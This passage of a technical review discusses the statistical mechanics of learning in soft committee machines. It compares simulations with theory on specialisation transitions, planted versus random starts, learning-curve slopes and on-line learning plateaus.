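The comparison relies on the earlier argument for using the Gibbs distribution. If the probability of reaching a set of weights depends only on its training loss, all students with the same loss are equally likely, as in the Gibbs distribution. We can then compare errors at equal training loss, but the transition need not occur at the same position.

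At α = 5, the theoretical curve has two branches. On the unspecialised one, the generalisation error is 0.015 whatever the training error. On the specialised one, the formulas for students close to the teacher give

ε_g/ε_t = α/(α − 1) = 1.25,

and β cancels. Solving the full equations for a training error of 0.0042, for example, gives a generalisation error of either 0.015 or about 0.0053. The first value belongs to β = 100 and the second to β of about 26, so comparing the branches at equal β would have mixed up different training errors.

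During training, both errors stayed almost constant for long periods, and Ahr and colleagues recorded each pair of values on these plateaus. A single run could pass through several plateaus. For small learning rates, the recorded pairs lay close to the two theoretical branches. A few lay between them, probably because the network was small. For η above about 2, the generalisation error could be well above the prediction, and near η = 5 it rose sharply.

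The overlaps between the student's own hidden units help explain the failure at large learning rates η. The theory predicts that these overlaps shrink as 1/K². They did so at small learning rates, but at large ones they stayed of order one for every K. The algorithm then favoured students with similar hidden units over others with equal training loss, so the condition behind the comparison no longer held.

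### Why averaged learning curves look smooth

An average over many runs can hide a sudden transition. Schwarze and Hertz also trained a soft committee with 45 inputs and three hidden units by backpropagation, with a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 passes through the data. They averaged over 50 runs, each with a new teacher and training set. The mean error levelled off, then fell smoothly to zero, although the theory of hard committees predicts a jump.

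The individual runs explain the difference. Some ended in a poor unspecialised state, while others came close to the teacher. If a fraction s of the runs has specialised, the mean error is

(1 − s)ε_unspecialised + sε_specialised,

which falls gradually when s rises gradually, even if no single student improves gradually. A histogram of the errors or overlaps would show the two groups.

In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* (1995), Müller, Finke and colleagues used a parallel computer to measure whole learning curves for small classifiers. One of their networks had eight inputs, eight hidden units and four output classes, with 108 weights and biases. They drew the labels at random from the class probabilities that the teacher produced. They trained students on up to 32,768 examples and averaged over 128 to 512 training sets for each teacher.

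For large P, statistical theory predicts that a student with m parameters has the error

ε = H₀ + m/(2P),

where ε is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class, and H₀ is the part due to the randomness of the labels. For 108 parameters, the slope against 1/P should be 54, and the measured slope was 57. A network with 16 inputs and ten hidden units had a slope of 104, while its 214 parameters would give 107. (The paper counts 212.) The law depends on the number of parameters in the same way as the soft committee's 1/(2αβ), but here the noise is in the labels rather than in the training.

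Below about 400 examples, or 3.7 per parameter, the smaller network's slope was only 24, as if it used fewer than half of its parameters. The curve then bent and for a while fell faster than 1/P. Müller and colleagues interpret the bend as the breaking of permutation symmetry. The student–teacher overlap, which they calculated from the hidden and output weights together, rose from 0.35 at 100 examples to 0.9 at 8,000, without a jump. Each value was the maximum over all 40,320 ways to pair the eight student units with the eight teacher units, so even an unrelated student would have an overlap above zero.

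With few examples, planted and random starts gave the same results. With many examples, random starts often ended in local minima with a somewhat higher error, but the slope was almost the same (56 instead of 57). These networks are well outside the range of the saddle-point equations because K equals N and the output weights are trainable. The results support the general picture of an early symmetric phase, but they cannot confirm a predicted threshold.

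### Langevin runs with 5,000 weights

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues ran the largest of the committee tests, with N = 500, K = 10 and noise-free labels. They used Langevin dynamics at β = 10 with weight decay λ = 0.1, and at β = 10,000 with λ = 0.01, where the student is close to a minimum of the penalised loss. For each point on the learning curve, they averaged 500 students from one long run on a single data set and measured the error on 1,000 fresh inputs.

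Random starts had independent Gaussian weights. Planted starts were the teacher's weights plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.7, which gives each student vector a normalised overlap of about 0.82 with its teacher vector. At each α, at least one kind of start produced an error close to that of a locally stable solution. At β = 10, the measured overlaps also matched the predictions, so a theory for large K already works well with ten hidden units.

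Planted and random starts gave different results where the equations have competing solutions. Planted runs followed the specialised branch from the α at which it first appears, even where it was only metastable. Random runs reached this branch only at an α larger than the one at which it becomes the equilibrium. At β = 10,000, random runs with less data than the transition requires matched the errors and overlaps of the memorising branch.

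Gradient descent without noise gave nearly the same errors as the typical minimisers in the theory, although it does not sample any distribution. Starting from random weights, it specialised only when α reached the thresholds given earlier, about 2.3 for ReLU units and 2.5 for erf units. For 5,000 weights, these correspond to 11,500 and 12,500 examples. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm is attracted to atypical configurations, which the equilibrium theory leaves out. They also mention replica symmetry breaking as a possible explanation for the slow Langevin runs. Both thresholds come from one data set with one gradient-descent run per point, so we do not know how much they vary between data sets.

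After a random start, the experimenter has to find which student unit matches which teacher unit before averaging the diagonal overlaps. To break the symmetry between hidden units, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues added random offsets of about 0.00001 to the output weights, the same for teacher and student, but these are too small to decide the pairing. Swapping two student units changes a typical output by only a few millionths, which changes βE by less than 0.001 even with 10,000 examples and β = 10,000. The error does not depend on the pairing.

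For classification with the hinge loss, they report only planted runs, whose accuracy agreed with the specialised branch. These runs test how accurate a specialised classifier is, but not whether training can produce one. The main text gives K = 10 for these runs and the supplement gives K = 100, so it is unclear how large the committee must be for the accuracies to agree.

### How a run can beat the Bayes-optimal error

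Some planted runs at β = 10,000 had a lower error than the Bayes-optimal student. This is possible because a planted run starts with information about the particular teacher. For example, a student that starts exactly at the teacher and never moves has zero error without any training examples. The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest average error only for methods that know nothing beyond the data, the teacher's prior and the noise level.

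Training should erase this information, because with fewer noise-free examples than weights, most students that fit all the data are far from the teacher. A run that sampled the fitting students properly would drift away from the teacher and lose its advantage. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute the low errors to slow relaxation, which kept the runs near their starting point. The network's finite size also contributes to the low errors, because the bound is an average and a single data set can be unusually easy.

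Simulations would contradict the bound only if they started from random weights and their error, averaged over many data sets, fell below it. The low errors all came from planted starts. They are still a reason for caution about the method, because a planted run can look stable when it has not had enough time to move away from its starting point.

### What small networks can and cannot test

In a small network, the barrier between two states may be too low to trap a run. We can estimate its height from the free entropy Φ of the large erf committee at β = 10. At the transition, α ≈ 8.0, the specialised and unspecialised states have the same Φ, and the dip between them is lower by 0.028. A student in the dip is therefore less likely than one at either peak by a factor of about exp(0.028NK):

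| Test | N | K | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biehl and colleagues, Oostwal and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 250 |
| Ahr and colleagues | 150 | 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| Pérez Ortiz and colleagues | 500 | 10 | 10⁶⁰ |

These are only rough guides, because the tests used other values of β and the formula assumes large K. They suggest that a long enough run with 200 weights could cross from one state to the other, while a run with 5,000 weights near the transition should in practice never cross. In the larger network, the experimenter therefore has to choose the state through the starting weights.

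Each of these committee tests reports only one value of N, so none measures how the escape time grows with N. Barbier and colleagues measured this growth in networks with K proportional to N and found that it was exponential when the output weights took a few discrete values. For narrow committees, the delay seen from random starts is consistent with a metastable state, but a slow algorithm could produce the same delay at a single N.

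The number of hidden units has its own effect. In their December 2025 paper on committees of ReLU units, Afanah and Rosenow calculate the first correction to the plateau of a large committee in the noisy limit. Inserting their overlaps into their error formula gives

ε_g = 1/4 − 1/(2π) + (1/K)[1/(2α̂) − 1/(4π)].

The printed result has a plus sign before 1/(4π), which is inconsistent with these overlaps. For K = 10, the error falls from 0.133 at α̂ = 1 to 0.091 at the transition. In a committee of this size, the error therefore declines throughout the "plateau", and the transition appears as a kink in the curve.

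The same paper predicts that the kink disappears when the teacher's width exceeds about a thousandth of N. The width is 0.02N in the runs of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues and 0.08N in the Monte Carlo runs, so if the prediction is right, neither should have a sharp transition. However, the calculation neglects the squares of the overlaps between student units. For unrelated student vectors, these squares would add K/(8πN) to the error. This is negligible at K/N = 0.02, but at K = N it is 0.04, more than three times the error of 0.011 that the paper predicts there. The prediction for very wide networks is therefore doubtful.

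### Plateaus during training

In on-line learning, each step uses one new example and then discards it. The number of steps equals the number of examples, so a plot of error against training time looks like a learning curve. Such plots have long plateaus. Biehl and colleagues call the equilibrium transitions the counterparts of these plateaus because both come from the symmetry between hidden units, although a plateau in time is not the same as a metastable state.

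*Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) explains that with a learning rate of η/N, each example changes the overlaps only by an amount of order 1/N. For large N, it therefore replaces the steps with differential equations for the overlaps in the time t = P/N. These equations have an unspecialised fixed point at which R = S. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* describes the plateau as the time the student spends near a repulsive fixed point of this kind.

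"Repulsive" means that a small difference Δ = R − S grows. Near the fixed point it grows as Δ(t) = Δ₀exp(κt), with some positive rate κ. Random starting weights have Δ₀ of order 1/√N, so the student needs a time of about

t ≈ (ln N)/(2κ)

to leave the plateau. Increasing N from 500 to 5,000,000 makes this time only about 2.5 times longer. In a metastable state, by contrast, small differences shrink, and the student has to wait for a rare fluctuation that carries it over the barrier. That waiting time grows exponentially with N.

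With an endless supply of examples and a small learning rate, on-line learning descends the generalisation error, where the unspecialised symmetric state is a saddle. Training on a fixed data set with noise adds the entropy term, which can turn the same state into a local optimum. The plateaus that Ahr and colleagues recorded are an intermediate case. Their students trained on a fixed data set, and their errors on the plateaus matched the predictions of the saddle-point equations.

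*Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, December 2025) studies the student at equilibrium and, despite its title, does not simulate training or follow it in time. Its plateau is a range of data sizes in which the equilibrium student remains unspecialised. Afanah and Rosenow connect this to dynamics by analogy. Earlier work found that on-line plateaus grow longer with the number of hidden units, which they see as consistent with their result that a very wide teacher keeps the student unspecialised.

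*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) attributes the longer plateaus to output normalisation, which divides the effective learning rate by K, so the student moves more slowly through the same sequence of states. When the student has more hidden units than the teacher, the plateau's length is proportional to K, while its height does not depend on K.

The starting weights can shorten or remove the plateau. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) uses a planted start for this purpose, with N = 50 and K = 200. The student begins with the teacher's weights plus noise half their size, so that a theory based on Gaussian overlaps can describe the whole training run. As in the Langevin tests, this shows how a student develops once it has some information about individual teacher units, but not how it would acquire that information.

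The algorithm also matters. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are more strongly correlated. They compared it with natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's output rather than its weights. In the limit of a small learning rate, natural gradient descent had no plateaus, however strong the correlation.
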